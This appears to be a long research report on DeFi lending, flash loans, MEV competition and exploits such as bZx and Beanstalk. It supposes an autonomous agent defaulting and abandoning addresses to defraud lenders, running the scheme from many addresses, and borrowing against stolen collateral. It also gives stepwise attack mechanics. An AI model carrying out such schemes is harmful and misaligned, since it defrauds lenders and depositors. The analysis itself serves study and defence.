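| 1 | $180 | $80 | $100 | 46% |
| 2 | $244 | $144 | $100 | 29% |
| 5 | $369 | $269 | $100 | 12% |
| 10 | $457 | $357 | $100 | 5.9% |
| Limit | $500 | $400 | $100 | 3.6% |

A flash loan can take the borrower almost to the last row in one transaction. There, a 10% rise in ether adds $50 to the equity. If ether instead falls 4% and a liquidator repays the whole debt with a 5% bonus, the liquidator takes $420 of the remaining $480 in collateral. The borrower is left with $60, a loss of 40% of their money.

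The largest position someone with equity E can build is E/(1 − 0.8), which is zero when E is zero. An agent with $20 of ether could build a position of nearly $100, but it could take away and spend at most $16.

Chiu and Danisman looked for this kind of borrowing in Aave's records. They counted a loan as leveraged if the user swapped the borrowed token for more collateral within a day and borrowed against it within another day. By this test, leverage made up about 20% of the money borrowed between January 2023 and May 2025 but only 8% of the loans. These loans came from 579 accounts, or 2% of active users. Longer time windows gave similar results. The test would miss anyone who builds the position in one step with a flash loan, because they borrow from the pool only once, so the true share is probably higher.

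Totals of DeFi borrowing therefore overstate how much money people have taken out to spend. In the last row, the borrower used the $400 of debt to buy ether that stayed in the lending protocol, leaving nothing to pay a supplier with.

### Aave's record from 2023 to 2025

Chiu and Danisman used public records of individual transactions to study version 3 of Aave on Ethereum from its launch on January 27, 2023, to May 6, 2025. Ethereum held about 85% of Aave's deposits, and version 3 averaged 72% of deposits across all versions during the period. For 2024, they compared Aave with the five largest banks in the United States and the five largest in Canada.

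| Average, 2024 | US banks | Canadian banks | Aave V3 on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | $886 billion | $569 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Loans as a share of deposits | 61.2% | 74.2% | 40.0% |
| Net interest margin | 2.48% | 1.69% | 0.64% |
| Non-performing loans | 0.59% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The last row is striking because Aave had checked nobody's income or identity. But the bank and Aave figures measure different things. A bank usually classes a loan as non-performing when the borrower is about 90 days behind on payments, even if the bank later recovers the full amount. Aave loans have no payment schedule, and Chiu and Danisman count only bad debt, which is the part still unpaid after liquidators have taken all the collateral. Their figure therefore excludes borrowers who lost all their collateral in a liquidation, provided the collateral covered the debt.

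Chiu and Danisman estimate that those borrowers lost 10% to 30% of the liquidated value, counting both liquidation fees and the opportunity cost of no longer holding the collateral when prices recovered, often within days. Fees alone came to between 5% and about 10% of the value liquidated in each of the ten largest waves of liquidations, which together made up about 80% of the total. In the largest wave, in August 2024, $258 million was liquidated and borrowers paid $14 million in fees.

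The upper figures are less reliable than the fees because they assume the borrower would have sold at the peak. The opportunity cost compares the liquidation price with the highest price over the following days, so it can never be negative, even if the price mostly fell. A borrower who would have held through the recovery without selling at the peak lost less.

Falling collateral prices accounted for 84% of the decline in borrowers' health factors in the hour before their largest liquidation, and interest accounted for 4%. These figures don't include how much interest had already reduced the safety margin over the preceding months, but they do show that liquidation tends to happen suddenly. Smaller borrowers were usually liquidated in the day before a wave of liquidations peaked, and the largest in the last two hours before the peak.

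Chiu and Danisman write that "deposits are never exposed to undercollateralized risk", but their own evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They describe a loss on Aave's previous version in November 2022, when a trader bet $63 million that CRV, the token of the exchange Curve, would fall, but its price rose. Liquidations left $1.3 million of bad debt, which Aave paid from its treasury and an insurance fund. Version 3 had no such case during the study, but its insurance fell from about 10 cents per dollar of deposits to about 2 cents in 2025.

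### The bad debt of April 2026

On April 18, 2026, someone stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $290 million. rsETH, a token issued by the Kelp project, is a claim on ether that earns rewards. The thief attacked the token's bridge, which locks rsETH on Ethereum and issues copies on cheaper networks. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* explains that a forged message, which only one verifier had to approve, made the bridge release locked tokens although nobody had destroyed the matching copies.

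The thief then deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens on Aave, where they counted as $221 million of collateral, and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. The health factors settled between 1.01 and 1.03. Selling that much rsETH on exchanges would probably have made its price collapse, but Aave valued it at the oracle price, and its contracts could not check where the tokens came from. Investigators have since linked the theft to North Korea, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* (2026).

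Aave's contracts worked as designed throughout. The trouble was that more rsETH now circulated than Kelp's reserves could back, so the collateral of honest borrowers was worth less too. Many of them had borrowed up to 95% of its value, which Aave allows when the collateral and the debt are both tied to ether. Aave calculated the damage in two ways:

- If every holder of rsETH shared the loss, each token would lose 15.12% of its value. Someone who owed $95 against $100 of rsETH would then have about $85 of collateral. Bad debt would total $123.7 million, most of it on Ethereum.
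- If only holders on the other networks bore the loss, their tokens would lose 73.54%. Bad debt would rise to $230.1 million, with none on Ethereum.

Spreading the loss across all borrowers reduces bad debt because each borrower's safety margin absorbs part of it. If the same loss falls on only some borrowers, most of it exceeds their margins.

The insurance was too small for either outcome. Aave's fund for ether losses on Ethereum held about $54 million, while projected ether losses there were $91.8 million in the first scenario. Depositors who had supplied four-fifths of the fund had already started the withdrawal process. The fund did not cover the other networks.

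Outsiders eventually covered the shortfall. Protos estimated the combined bad debt of Aave and Compound at $246 million. A coalition called DeFi United pledged enough ether to restore the backing of rsETH, Aave liquidated the thief's positions in May, and contributions passed $320 million, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. Nothing in the code required anyone to pay, and a proposal to the Aave DAO (2026), the token holders who govern the protocol, classed the DAO's own contribution as a voluntary donation.

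The zero in Chiu and Danisman's table is accurate for 2024, and it shows that liquidators could keep up with that year's falls in the price of ether. It is little evidence of what happens when collateral loses its backing faster than anyone can sell it. Depositors seem to have become wary of that risk. Protos found that deposits on Aave were still 43% lower, at $14.9 billion, four months after the theft.

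The case also shows how an agent could use stolen assets as collateral. By borrowing against them, the thief converted most of their value into ether that could be moved elsewhere.

### Why a good repayment record doesn't secure a loan

An agent with nothing to deposit could try to borrow on its address's public repayment record, but it can abandon the address after a default. Chiu and Danisman conclude that DeFi protocols cannot rely on trust or reputation, because borrowers are identified only by their addresses. The same difficulty led Bertomeu and colleagues to give up on measuring how indebted individual investors were, because large investors use several accounts that nobody can reliably add together.

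A record makes a borrower repay only if losing it would hurt. Let D be the debt, V the value of the future business that the old account can get and a new one can't, and K the cost of building an equally good record at a new address. A borrower who defaults can either give up V or pay K to recover it, and will choose whichever is cheaper. If they care only about money and the lender has no other hold on them, they repay when

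D ≤ the smaller of V and K

If the lender treats new accounts the same as old ones, V and K are both zero, and no loan is safe. If it requires a borrowing history, it can safely lend about as much as it costs to fake that history, and an account can build one cheaply by borrowing small sums and repaying them.

A lender might start every account at $10, charge 1% per loan and double the limit after each repayment. After ten repayments, a borrower has paid about $102 in interest and can borrow $10,240. The borrower can then take that loan, abandon the address and start again at $10, and software can do this from a thousand addresses at once. If honest borrowers also take eleven loans and repay them all, the lender needs the interest from about 50 of them to cover one default.

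Raising the limit more slowly makes the scheme less profitable, but it also makes the loans less useful to honest borrowers. Banks avoid this tradeoff because they tie their records to a person, who can't easily get a new identity.

If an agent sells a service and its customers know it by its address, keeping that address could be worth thousands of dollars a month. A lender might extend credit up to some part of that, since the agent would lose business by disappearing. But the lender can't seize the customers' goodwill, and the agent loses its incentive to repay when the business is about to fail, which is when borrowers most often need money. The agent's operator could also tell the customers about a new address.

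Chiu and Danisman suggest that digital identity could help by letting borrowers prove selected facts about themselves without revealing everything. Lenders would most need proof that a borrower has not defaulted under another identity. The issuer of the credential would have to check this first, and for an agent, that would mean checking whoever runs it.

### Lenders who brought the credit check back

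Several DeFi projects have made unsecured loans anyway. They did it by finding someone to vet the borrower.

Maple had credit firms choose the borrowers, set the terms and manage pools of other people's deposits. Its borrowers were mostly crypto trading companies. In December 2022 one of them, Orthogonal Trading, defaulted on about $36 million, and Maple accused it of misrepresenting its losses from the collapse of the exchange FTX. The vetting had relied on Orthogonal's own account of its finances. Maple later moved mostly to loans with collateral but continued to screen its borrowers.

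TrueFi let holders of its token vote on loans to approved companies. The voters could judge a company's reputation, but their approval gave lenders no claim on the company's assets. When the investment firm Blockwater defaulted in October 2022, lenders had to rely on legal proceedings to try to recover their money.

Goldfinch lent to businesses in developing countries, many of them lenders themselves. Investors called backers examined each deal and took the first losses, which gave them a reason to be careful. One borrower, the Kenyan arm of the motorcycle-taxi finance company Tugende, defaulted in 2023. The blockchain had recorded the loan, but the motorcycles and the customers' payments were in East Africa, where no smart contract could seize them.

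Aave lets depositors allow another account to borrow against their collateral, which it calls credit delegation. If that account doesn't repay, the depositor bears the loss instead of the pool, so the depositor has to vet the borrower. When Aave introduced credit delegation in 2020, the first borrower, the exchange DeversiFi, signed a legal agreement with the lender.

| Lender | Who vets the borrower | Who loses first in a default | What the lender can pursue |
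|---|---|---|---|
| Maple (early unsecured pools) | Credit firms | Depositors, after any funds set aside for losses | The borrowing company |
| TrueFi | Token holders, among approved companies | Depositors, after any funds set aside for losses | The borrowing company |
| Goldfinch | Backers | Backers | The business and its assets |
| Aave credit delegation | The depositor who delegates | That depositor | Whoever signed an agreement, if anyone did |

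An autonomous agent could use credit delegation today without any change to Aave's code, because the protocol doesn't check whether the borrowing account belongs to software. The agent needs a depositor willing to risk their own collateral on it. A developer might do this for an agent they built and can switch off. A stranger would want a contract with the developer, who would then be the borrower in practice.

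A lender could instead keep the loan in a smart contract that lets the agent trade with the money but not withdraw it. The agent couldn't walk away with the loan, but it could still lose everything in bad trades, or deliberately lose the money to another account it controls. To guard against this, the lender would have to restrict which markets the agent can use and ask it to deposit money to cover the first losses. That deposit is collateral, so the agent would again need money of its own to borrow, and it still couldn't spend the loan on a server.

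## What blockchain records show about borrowers, uses and profits

Every flash loan leaves a public record. Mandin used those records to count flash loans on Ethereum and ten other blockchains that run the same kind of contract, including Polygon, Arbitrum, Optimism and Base. These 11 blockchains held over 70% of the money in DeFi in August 2024. He looked for lenders by reading news reports and searching contracts for function names containing "flash", then read each lender's documentation and code to confirm that it made flash loans.

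By January 2025 he had counted nearly 24 million flash loans, worth over $3 trillion. About 10 million of them, worth over $2 trillion, were made in 2024. The average loan was around $125,000, but loans on Ethereum averaged over $3 million, while those on Optimism, the network with the next highest average, averaged just over $40,000. These averages imply that Ethereum accounted for most of the money but only about a million of the loans.

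Flash swaps were the most common design in 2021 and 2022, and basic flash loans made up a growing share after that. Flash mints made up about 4,000 of the 24 million.

### What borrowers did with the money

A blockchain doesn't record why anyone borrowed. Mandin inferred the purpose from the other contracts that took part in the same transaction.

| Use | Rule for identifying it | What Mandin found |
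|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | At least two swaps, and no contracts besides lenders, exchanges and tokens | Over 75% of loans; median near $100 or less |
| Wash trading | Same kinds of contract, but only one exchange pool | Median near $100 or less |
| Liquidation | A function name containing "liquida" | Large spikes around market crashes |
| Changes to existing loans | Aave's own log entries for collateral swaps, debt swaps and repayment from collateral | Steady growth |
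| Exploit | A match with a published report of an attack | Average loan in the millions |
| Unknown | None of the above | Over 13% of loans; average size close to that of exploits |

The arbitrage rule doesn't test whether the trader made a profit, and Mandin acknowledges that calculating profits would classify the loans more reliably. The 75% is best read as the share of loans that funded a round of trading between exchanges.

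Mandin suspects, because the unknown loans were so large, that many were unreported attacks. Size is weak evidence of this, because flash loans used to build a leveraged position or refinance a debt outside Aave would also be classed as unknown, and people with large collateral take large loans.

The small size of the typical arbitrage loan makes sense given the network's low fees. The median flash loan transaction in the data cost about 3 cents in gas, so a bot can profit from a price gap worth 10 cents.

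### What lenders earned and how much they can lend

The 93 lenders in the data collected just over $90 million in fees, or about 0.003% of the value they lent. Eighteen never charged a fee. The total falls to about $60 million without the exploits, so attackers paid roughly a third of the fees. It falls to just over $40 million if the unknown loans are also excluded.

The size of a single loan depends on how much the pools hold, not on the $3 trillion total. Aave's pools held over $20 billion across eight networks in early 2025, according to Mandin. By August 2026, after the rsETH theft, Protos put the figure at $14.9 billion.

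Even the lower figure is far more than anyone could flash-borrow at once, because each loan draws on one token on one network. At Aave's peak on Ethereum, about 3% of deposits were still available as dollar stablecoins, worth about $900 million. If the share was similar in August 2026, hundreds of millions of dollars were available. Much more was available in ether and related tokens. A borrower can also take loans from several lenders in the same transaction.

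For arbitrage, these limits rarely matter. A newcomer's income depends on finding a price gap and trading on it before anyone else.

### How a rival copies a trade

Transactions on Ethereum normally wait in a public queue, the mempool, until a new block includes them. Blocks come about every 12 seconds. Anyone can read the queue, and those who can choose, insert or reorder the transactions in a block can profit from what they read. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Searchers are the people and firms that look for it with automated bots.

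Suppose a newcomer finds the arbitrage trade described earlier, which needs a loan of $48,809 and gains $2,358 before gas, and sends it to the mempool with a $20 tip:

1. A rival's bot reads the pending transaction and tests what would happen if it ran the same trades itself.
2. The test shows a profit, so the bot sends its own version with a $200 tip.
3. The rival's transaction goes first because it pays more, and its trades close the price gap.
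4. The newcomer's transaction runs next, cannot repay its loan and reverts. The newcomer still pays for gas.

This is front-running. Mandin describes the same danger in liquidations, where a block producer can spot a pending liquidation and replace it with a copy of its own, funded by a flash loan.

Searchers on Ethereum mostly avoid the mempool for this reason. They send their trades privately to block builders, firms that assemble blocks for validators to propose. A searcher submits a bundle, which contains the transactions and a payment to the builder. If several searchers want the same opportunity, the highest bid usually wins, and the losers pay nothing because the builder leaves their bundles out of the block.

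Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, found that searchers have moved almost entirely to private channels. Bots sent only about 1.2% of almost 1.7 million successful arbitrage trades and liquidations on Ethereum through the public queue between September 2023 and July 2025.

A private bundle is hidden from rivals but not from the builder, who could copy the trade and discard the original. Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, worked out how a searcher should bid under this threat. Let v be the value of the trade, b the bid that would normally win, γ the fraction of v that the builder could capture by copying, and ε the probability that the builder cheats when it pays to. The searcher can bid b and hope, or bid γv, at which point copying earns the builder nothing extra. The expected profits, if the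 searcher has the best bid, are:

normal bid: (1 − ε) · (v − b)

safe bid: (1 − γ) · v

If a trade is worth $1,000, the normal bid is $450 and γ = 0.74, the safe bid costs $740 and leaves the searcher $260. The normal bid leaves $550 if the builder is honest and nothing if the builder cheats, so the searcher should make the safe bid if the chance of cheating is above about 53%.

The 0.74 is Adadurov and colleagues' estimate for arbitrage. They observed that searchers bid about 45% of the value of small trades and about 75% of the value of large ones, and took the higher share as the amount needed to deter builders from copying a trade. Stronger competition for large trades could produce the same pattern, so the bids alone don't establish that builders copy trades.

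A searcher who distrusts a builder has few alternatives. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) reports that one builder, Titan, produced around half of Ethereum's blocks in May 2026. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that a small group makes 87% of the builder-made blocks on BNB Smart Chain.

### What builders take

Adadurov and colleagues examined 2.2 million Ethereum transactions that extracted MEV between September 2024 and August 2025. Searchers made $168.5 million from them and passed $101.3 million, or 60%, to builders. The last column below shows the builders' total receipts divided by the total value of the trades.

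| Type | Transactions | Median value | Average share paid to builder | Share of all dollars paid to builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage with no target transaction | 915,194 | $3.15 | 67% | 35% |
| Backrun | 405,701 | $2.28 | 76% | 65% |
| Liquidation | 4,759 | $157.30 | 68% | 33% |
| Sandwich | 890,967 | $3.01 | 95% | 87% |

A backrun is a trade placed just after someone else's, to profit from the price change it caused. In a sandwich, the searcher buys just before a user's trade and sells just after it, which gives the user a worse price. Flash loans can't fund a sandwich, because the user's transaction comes between the searcher's two.

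The two percentages for arbitrage differ because the first gives a $3 trade the same weight as a $3 million trade. The builder got about two thirds of the typical trade but only 35% of the total dollars, so searchers must have kept most of the money in a few very large trades. The same applies to liquidations. A newcomer is more likely to pay the builder a share close to the first figure, since large opportunities are rare and attract the best-equipped searchers.

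In one exceptional trade, the builder took 73% of the gross profit. *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage* (2026), a study of ways to detect arbitrage trades, describes a bot that flash-borrowed 14,176 ether in token form and found a route through three exchange pools that turned 17.72 ether into about 17,930. Of the 17,912 ether in gross profit, the bot paid the builder 13,088 and its operator kept 4,824, worth over $9 million at $2,000 per ether.

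### What a newcomer could earn

Excluding sandwich attacks, searchers in Adadurov and colleagues' data kept about $58 million over the year. This total covers all the Ethereum trades in the dataset of the kinds a flash borrower could make, including those that searchers funded with their own money. It is tiny compared with the trillions of dollars lent.

Sarenche and Liu analysed 577,264 arbitrage transactions on Ethereum from roughly the year 2023. The 855 contracts behind them took in $37.79 million and kept $8.88 million, or 23%, after fees and bids. That share is well below what arbitrageurs kept in the later dataset, though the periods and methods differ.

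Among the contracts that traded most often, the top 11 made about 45% of all the profit, or some $370,000 each. Another 616 contracts, 72% of the total, ranked lowest among those that neither traded especially often nor earned especially high margins. A newcomer's first contract would probably fall into this lowest-ranked group. Together, the 616 contracts made about $79,000 in the year, or less than $130 each, from an average of 53 trades per contract.

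The 74 contracts that Sarenche and Liu classed as margin-oriented made an average of $375 per trade, about 30 times as much as the high-volume group, and even the weakest of them typically kept over a third of their revenue. They seem to have faced less competition. But these contracts were chosen because their average profits were among the highest, and together they made only 3,323 trades.

Optimism and Base, which have lower fees than Ethereum, have no public mempool, and during the study period they had no equivalent of Ethereum's bundle service. On each network, a single operator receives and orders the transactions, and a new block comes every two seconds. Many bots there send a stream of transactions without first looking for a trade. Each transaction checks prices as it runs and stops if there is nothing to gain.

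*How a MEV bot hunts without a mempool*, a Flashbots forum post with data from April to June 2026, describes a bot whose failed attempts each cost a fraction of a cent. The bot worked in bursts, and the bursts that covered their gas costs lasted longer because the bot kept probing while opportunities remained.

But Pahari and colleagues counted about 50 attempts that changed nothing for every successful trade on Base, and about 20 on Optimism. When they subtracted the cost of those attempts from the bots' earnings, the share of bots that made a profit fell sharply.

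| Network | Profitable, counting only successful trades | Profitable, counting failed attempts too | Combined profit of all bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 75% | 72% | 289,583 ETH |
| Optimism | 60% | 24% | 577 ETH |
| Base | 82% | 28% | 2,808 ETH |

Actual profits on Ethereum were probably far lower than the table shows. Pahari and colleagues deduct transaction fees from revenue, so a bid that a searcher paid to the builder as a separate transfer would still count as profit.

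Bots on Base made an average profit of about a quarter of an ether each over 23 months, or roughly $520 at $2,000 per ether. The 6% of bots that sometimes calculated their trades in advance and sometimes searched as they ran made 79% of the profit. Arbitrage bots that only searched as they ran lost a combined 28 ether.

Bots that probed for liquidations did better, with 71% of them on Base and 62% on Optimism making a profit. But the sums could be small. One of the ten most active liquidators across Arbitrum, Base and Optimism in *Signals and Spoils* (2026) made $1,379.63 in total. It averaged $26.53 per liquidation, which implies 52 liquidations. Its median profit per liquidation, after the cost of repeated attempts, was $19.17, and its worst result was a loss of $13.25.

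All these figures overstate a newcomer's chances of profit. Pahari and colleagues identified bots by their successful trades, so their data omits bots that never succeeded. Sarenche and Liu's dataset contains no failed bids. Blockchains also don't record what operators spent on servers, data or months of programming.

An agent with only enough money for gas could therefore enter this market, but it would probably lose a little or make a few hundred dollars. A rare discovery could earn millions, but a newcomer can't learn from the averages how to find one.

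### Does easier borrowing let new people in?

Mandin concludes that flash loans expand access to liquidity and that highly sophisticated people use them. Both can be true because a flash loan removes the need for capital but none of the other requirements. A borrower who wants to arbitrage must write or obtain a contract, follow prices across many exchanges in real time and act before anyone else. *Light into Darkness Demystifying Profit Strategies Throughout the MEV Bot Lifecycle* identified 20 strategies in the code of 2,052 bots, which gives some idea of the competition a beginner faces.

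He infers skill from the difficulty of the task and has no information about the people who do it. The inference is sound for anyone who wrote their own bot but weaker for someone who copied or bought one.

The argument that flash loans widen access to capital depends on the size of the loan. Anyone who can pay for a server can find $100, so lack of money can't explain the typical arbitrage loan. Convenience is a better explanation, because a trader who borrows doesn't have to hold some of every token in case a price gap appears, and Mandin counted over 430,000 exchange pools on the 11 networks. Access to capital matters for the multimillion-dollar loans on Ethereum, but those are a small share of loans by number.

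Flash loans also can't fund the large market in trades between blockchain exchanges and centralized ones such as Binance, where a company holds customers' money. One side of each trade happens outside the blockchain, so the whole trade can't fit in an atomic transaction, and the searcher needs capital in both places. Sarenche and Liu cite an earlier finding that 11 searchers accounted for over 80% of the volume. Two of the leading searchers, SCP and Wintermute, kept only 10% to 15% of their revenue, according to *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), though the rest went to builders with which they were integrated.

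Mandin found much less concentration within flash loan arbitrage. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of participants' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 100 equal participants score 100. On Ethereum and Polygon, the index had been below 1,000 since January 2022, which indicates strong competition. On Arbitrum and BNB, it had begun to rise again by the end of 2024.

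But this calculation treats each address as a separate participant, and one searcher can have many addresses. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) notes that searchers switch between sending addresses to get around the rule that an account's transactions must run in order. A monopolist who divided its trades equally among 100 addresses would score 100. The index also counts loans instead of profits, so a thousand 10-cent trades outweigh one that earned a million dollars.

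Sarenche and Liu group transactions by contract, which avoids the problem of changing addresses, but a searcher who runs several contracts can still be counted more than once. Mandin treats the number of borrowing addresses as an upper limit on the number of users. The true number could be much smaller, and concentration much higher, than either method suggests.

The records also show little about what kind of user made a decision. A bot that reacts within a two-second block is clearly not waiting for a person to approve each trade. But the transaction would look the same whether the bot's operator wrote a fixed rule years earlier or an AI model picked the trade a moment before.

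## Case reports: bZx in 2020, Beanstalk in 2022 and Makina in 2026

Newcomers earn little from arbitrage because rivals compete for every price gap. Attackers have made far more by using borrowed money to change a price or vote count that a contract relied on, then taking the profit before the loan came due. They did this to the lending platform bZx in February 2020, the stablecoin project Beanstalk in April 2022 and the asset manager Makina in January 2026. Each time, the flash lenders were repaid and the profit came from other people's deposits.

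### A bet that bZx should have refused

bZx made ordinary loans and also let customers place leveraged bets with its lenders' money. On February 15, 2020, someone flash-borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX and did the following in one transaction, which Qin and colleagues reconstructed from the blockchain:

1. They deposited 5,500 ETH with Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin.
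2. They put up 1,300 ETH at bZx for a bet that ether would fall against bitcoin. bZx added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and used it all to buy WBTC on Uniswap.
3. They sold their own 112 WBTC in the same Uniswap pool for 6,871 ETH.
4. They repaid dYdX.

The Uniswap pool held 2,818 ETH before bZx traded twice that amount into it. bZx paid an average of 110 ETH per WBTC, three times the price before the trade, and got 51 WBTC. The attacker then sold WBTC into the pool, where bZx's trade had raised the price.

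| After | Ether in hand | WBTC in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the flash loan | 10,000 | 0 |
| Borrowing from Compound | 4,500 | 112 |
| Placing the bet at bZx | 3,200 | 112 |
| Selling the WBTC | 10,071 | 0 |
| Repaying dYdX | 71 | 0 |

bZx's design assumed that a bet would be worth more than its debt at the moment the customer placed it. This one was worth about 2,007 ETH against a debt of 4,338. bZx's contracts included a check that should have cancelled such a bet, but they didn't run it properly.

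The 71 ETH was the smaller part of the profit. The attacker still had 5,500 flash-borrowed ETH at Compound as collateral for a 112 WBTC loan that outlasted the transaction. Over the next two days they bought back the WBTC in small amounts for 4,378 ETH and recovered the collateral, which brought the total profit to 1,194 ETH, or about $350,000. They could leave the ether at Compound only because the overpriced sale on Uniswap raised enough to repay dYdX. Keeping the loan open also carried a risk that flash loans normally avoid, since a rise in bitcoin against ether during those two days would have reduced the profit.

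bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ETH, almost twice what the attacker made. The other 1,137 ETH or so stayed in the Uniswap pool, where WBTC was now far too cheap. The next trader to notice could collect it, and Qin and colleagues put that opportunity at about $286,000.

### A stablecoin at two and a half times its value

Three days later, someone attacked bZx through its price oracle. bZx accepted the stablecoin sUSD as collateral and took sUSD's price from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. As mentioned earlier, bZx recovered its flash loan in this attack but lost money on a second loan.

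The attacker flash-borrowed 7,500 ETH from bZx and spent 900 of it on sUSD at the two exchanges. Those purchases pushed the price of sUSD in ether to about two and a half times the market price. The attacker then spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD from its issuer, Synthetix, whose price hadn't moved. They deposited all 1.1 million sUSD at bZx as collateral and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it, although the collateral was worth only 4,099 ETH at market prices.

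| | Ether |
|---|---|
| Lost by bZx's lenders | 2,700 |
| Kept by the attacker | 2,381 |
| Overpaid for sUSD to distort the price | 319 |

The attacker's profit was worth about $634,900. The manipulation cost 319 ETH, which went to the exchanges' liquidity providers and to the traders who later corrected the price.

Qin and colleagues report returns above 500,000% for both attacks, counting only the transaction fees as the investment. By their own figures, the second attack made $634,900 on a fee of $119, or about 534,000%, but the first made about $350,000 on fees of $132, or only about 264,000%. Both percentages are high mostly because the fees were so small. Neither includes the time the attackers spent finding the flaw, or what they may have spent on ideas that failed.

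### What better-chosen amounts would have earned

Because the transaction is atomic, an attacker who knows every pool's balances can calculate the result of each step exactly. Qin and colleagues used this to work out how much the attackers could have made by following the same steps with different amounts. They wrote each step as a function:

Sᵢ = Tᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁; pᵢ)

Here S is the set of all relevant balances, T is the rule that the exchange or lender follows, and p is the amount the attacker chooses at that step. A standard optimization program then searched for the amounts that would leave the attacker with the most ether while repaying the flash loan and keeping every balance at or above zero.

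| Attack | Profit with the original amounts | Best profit in the model | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged bet | 1,172 ETH | 2,779 ETH | 6.1 milliseconds |
| Price manipulation | 2,381 ETH | 6,324 ETH | 12.9 milliseconds |

The model slightly underestimates the first attack's actual profit of 1,194 ETH because it ignores trading fees and rounds some figures.

Qin and colleagues put the improved profits at $829,500 and $1.1 million, or 2.37 and 1.73 times the actual profits. The 1.73 doesn't match the table, where 6,324 ETH is 2.66 times the actual profit. When they ran the most profitable version of the attack on a private copy of the blockchain, it needed more computing than a block allowed in February 2020. A smaller version that would have fit made 4,167 ETH, or 1.75 times the actual profit, which is close to the 1.73 they reported.

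Neither of the best plans used the whole flash loan. The first needed about 3,900 of the 10,000 ETH and the second about 5,000 of the 7,500. Qin and colleagues conclude that more capital would not have raised the returns, because the exchanges were too small to absorb it. A wealthy attacker would therefore have had no advantage over one who could only pay for gas, provided both knew about the flaw.

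The optimizer took milliseconds, but it solved only the part of the problem that comes after an attack is discovered. It starts from a known sequence of steps, and a person has to write the formula for each one. Finding a new attack this way would require trying every combination of steps, and the number of combinations explodes as the list of possible steps grows, so the optimizer's speed is less alarming than it seems.

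### Prices that one transaction can't move

A lender can protect itself from a distorted price by using an average over time. Each price counts in proportion to how long it lasted:

average price = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + …)

A price that exists only inside one transaction lasts zero seconds, so a flash loan of any size can't move the average.

Someone with their own money can still move the average price. In the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 ETH, spending 2,000,000 dollars pushes the price from 2,000 to 8,000 dollars. If that price lasts for one 12-second block, a 30-minute average rises to only 2,040 dollars. Other traders would then correct the price, leaving the manipulator with 500 ETH worth 1,000,000 dollars. Moving the average by 2% would therefore lose the manipulator 1,000,000 dollars, which is a poor trade. Averaging gives less protection to a token with a small pool,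 since moving its price costs less, and against anyone who can build several blocks in a row and keep other traders out of them.

An average price lags behind real changes in the market. If ether falls suddenly from $2,000 to $1,400, the 30-minute average is still $1,900 five minutes later. A lender that allows an 80% loan-to-value ratio would then lend $1,520 against ether worth $1,400, and anyone could deposit ether, take the loan and never repay it. A shorter window reduces this danger but makes manipulation cheaper.

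Lenders can instead take prices from outside, and *Security Analysis of DeFi* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of doing so. Compound uses Chainlink, a network that combines prices from many providers and tracks their reputations. MakerDAO takes the median of the prices its sources report, then waits an hour before using it so that people have time to react to a mistake. With 15 sources, at least eight must be dishonest to push the median outside the range of the honest reports. The delay has the same drawback as an average, because the lender works with an old price during a crash.

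An outside price can also be wrong without any dishonesty, as in Aave's error of March 2026. Even a correct price helps little if nobody can sell the collateral at that price, which was the problem with the stolen rsETH.

Better price data would probably have stopped the sUSD attack. It would not alone have stopped the leveraged bet, because bZx lost that money in a real trade at a terrible price. Qin and colleagues suggest that exchanges could refuse any transaction with slippage above 100%. This rule would have blocked bZx's purchase of WBTC, which had 200% slippage, but not the purchases that distorted the price of sUSD, which had only about 60%. Exchanges could also refuse money that an account didn't have in the previous block, but this would block honest arbitrage too. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestions are not foolproof and would hamper normal use.

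Later protocols repeated bZx's mistake. Li and colleagues attribute a loss of about $35 million at Vee Finance in September 2021 to an oracle that used only pool prices.

### How a loan took control of Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued Bean, a stablecoin that relied on credit instead of full collateral to stay at one dollar. People who deposited Beans, or shares in exchange pools that traded Beans, received votes on changes to the protocol. A proposal that passed could run new code with full control over the deposits.

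Ordinary proposals took days, but Beanstalk had a faster rule for emergencies such as a newly discovered bug. Once a proposal was 24 hours old, a two-thirds majority could put it into effect immediately. The rule was safe only if anyone with two-thirds of the votes had a lasting interest in Beanstalk. But new deposits carried votes at once, so someone could hold that majority for a few seconds and have no interest in Beanstalk afterward.

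The attacker made a proposal on April 16, 2022. Beanstalk accepted proposals only from people with a minimum stake, so the attacker bought roughly $200,000 worth of Beans to qualify. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proposal named a contract the attacker had not yet put on the blockchain. Other voters had a day to review the proposal but couldn't read the code it would run.

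The next day, the attacker flash-borrowed about $1 billion in stablecoins, exchanged them for pool shares and deposited the shares. If everyone else has V votes and a new deposit creates B more, the depositor's share is

share = B / (V + B)

A two-thirds majority therefore requires B = 2V, or twice as many votes as everyone else combined. The attacker had about 80% of the votes, or four times as many as everyone else. They voted for the proposal and executed it, and its code sent them all the deposits, including their own. They converted enough of the deposits to repay the flash loans before the transaction ended.

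The 24-hour wait didn't stop the attack because it came before the vote. If it had come between the vote and the execution, the attacker would have had to repay the loan a day before receiving any of the deposits, and the transaction would have reverted for lack of money.

Wango et al. and Li et al. both put Beanstalk's loss at $182 million, but the attacker kept about 24,800 ETH, worth roughly $76 million at the time. Most of the gap comes from counting Beans at one dollar each, and a little comes from the fees for borrowing and trading a billion dollars.

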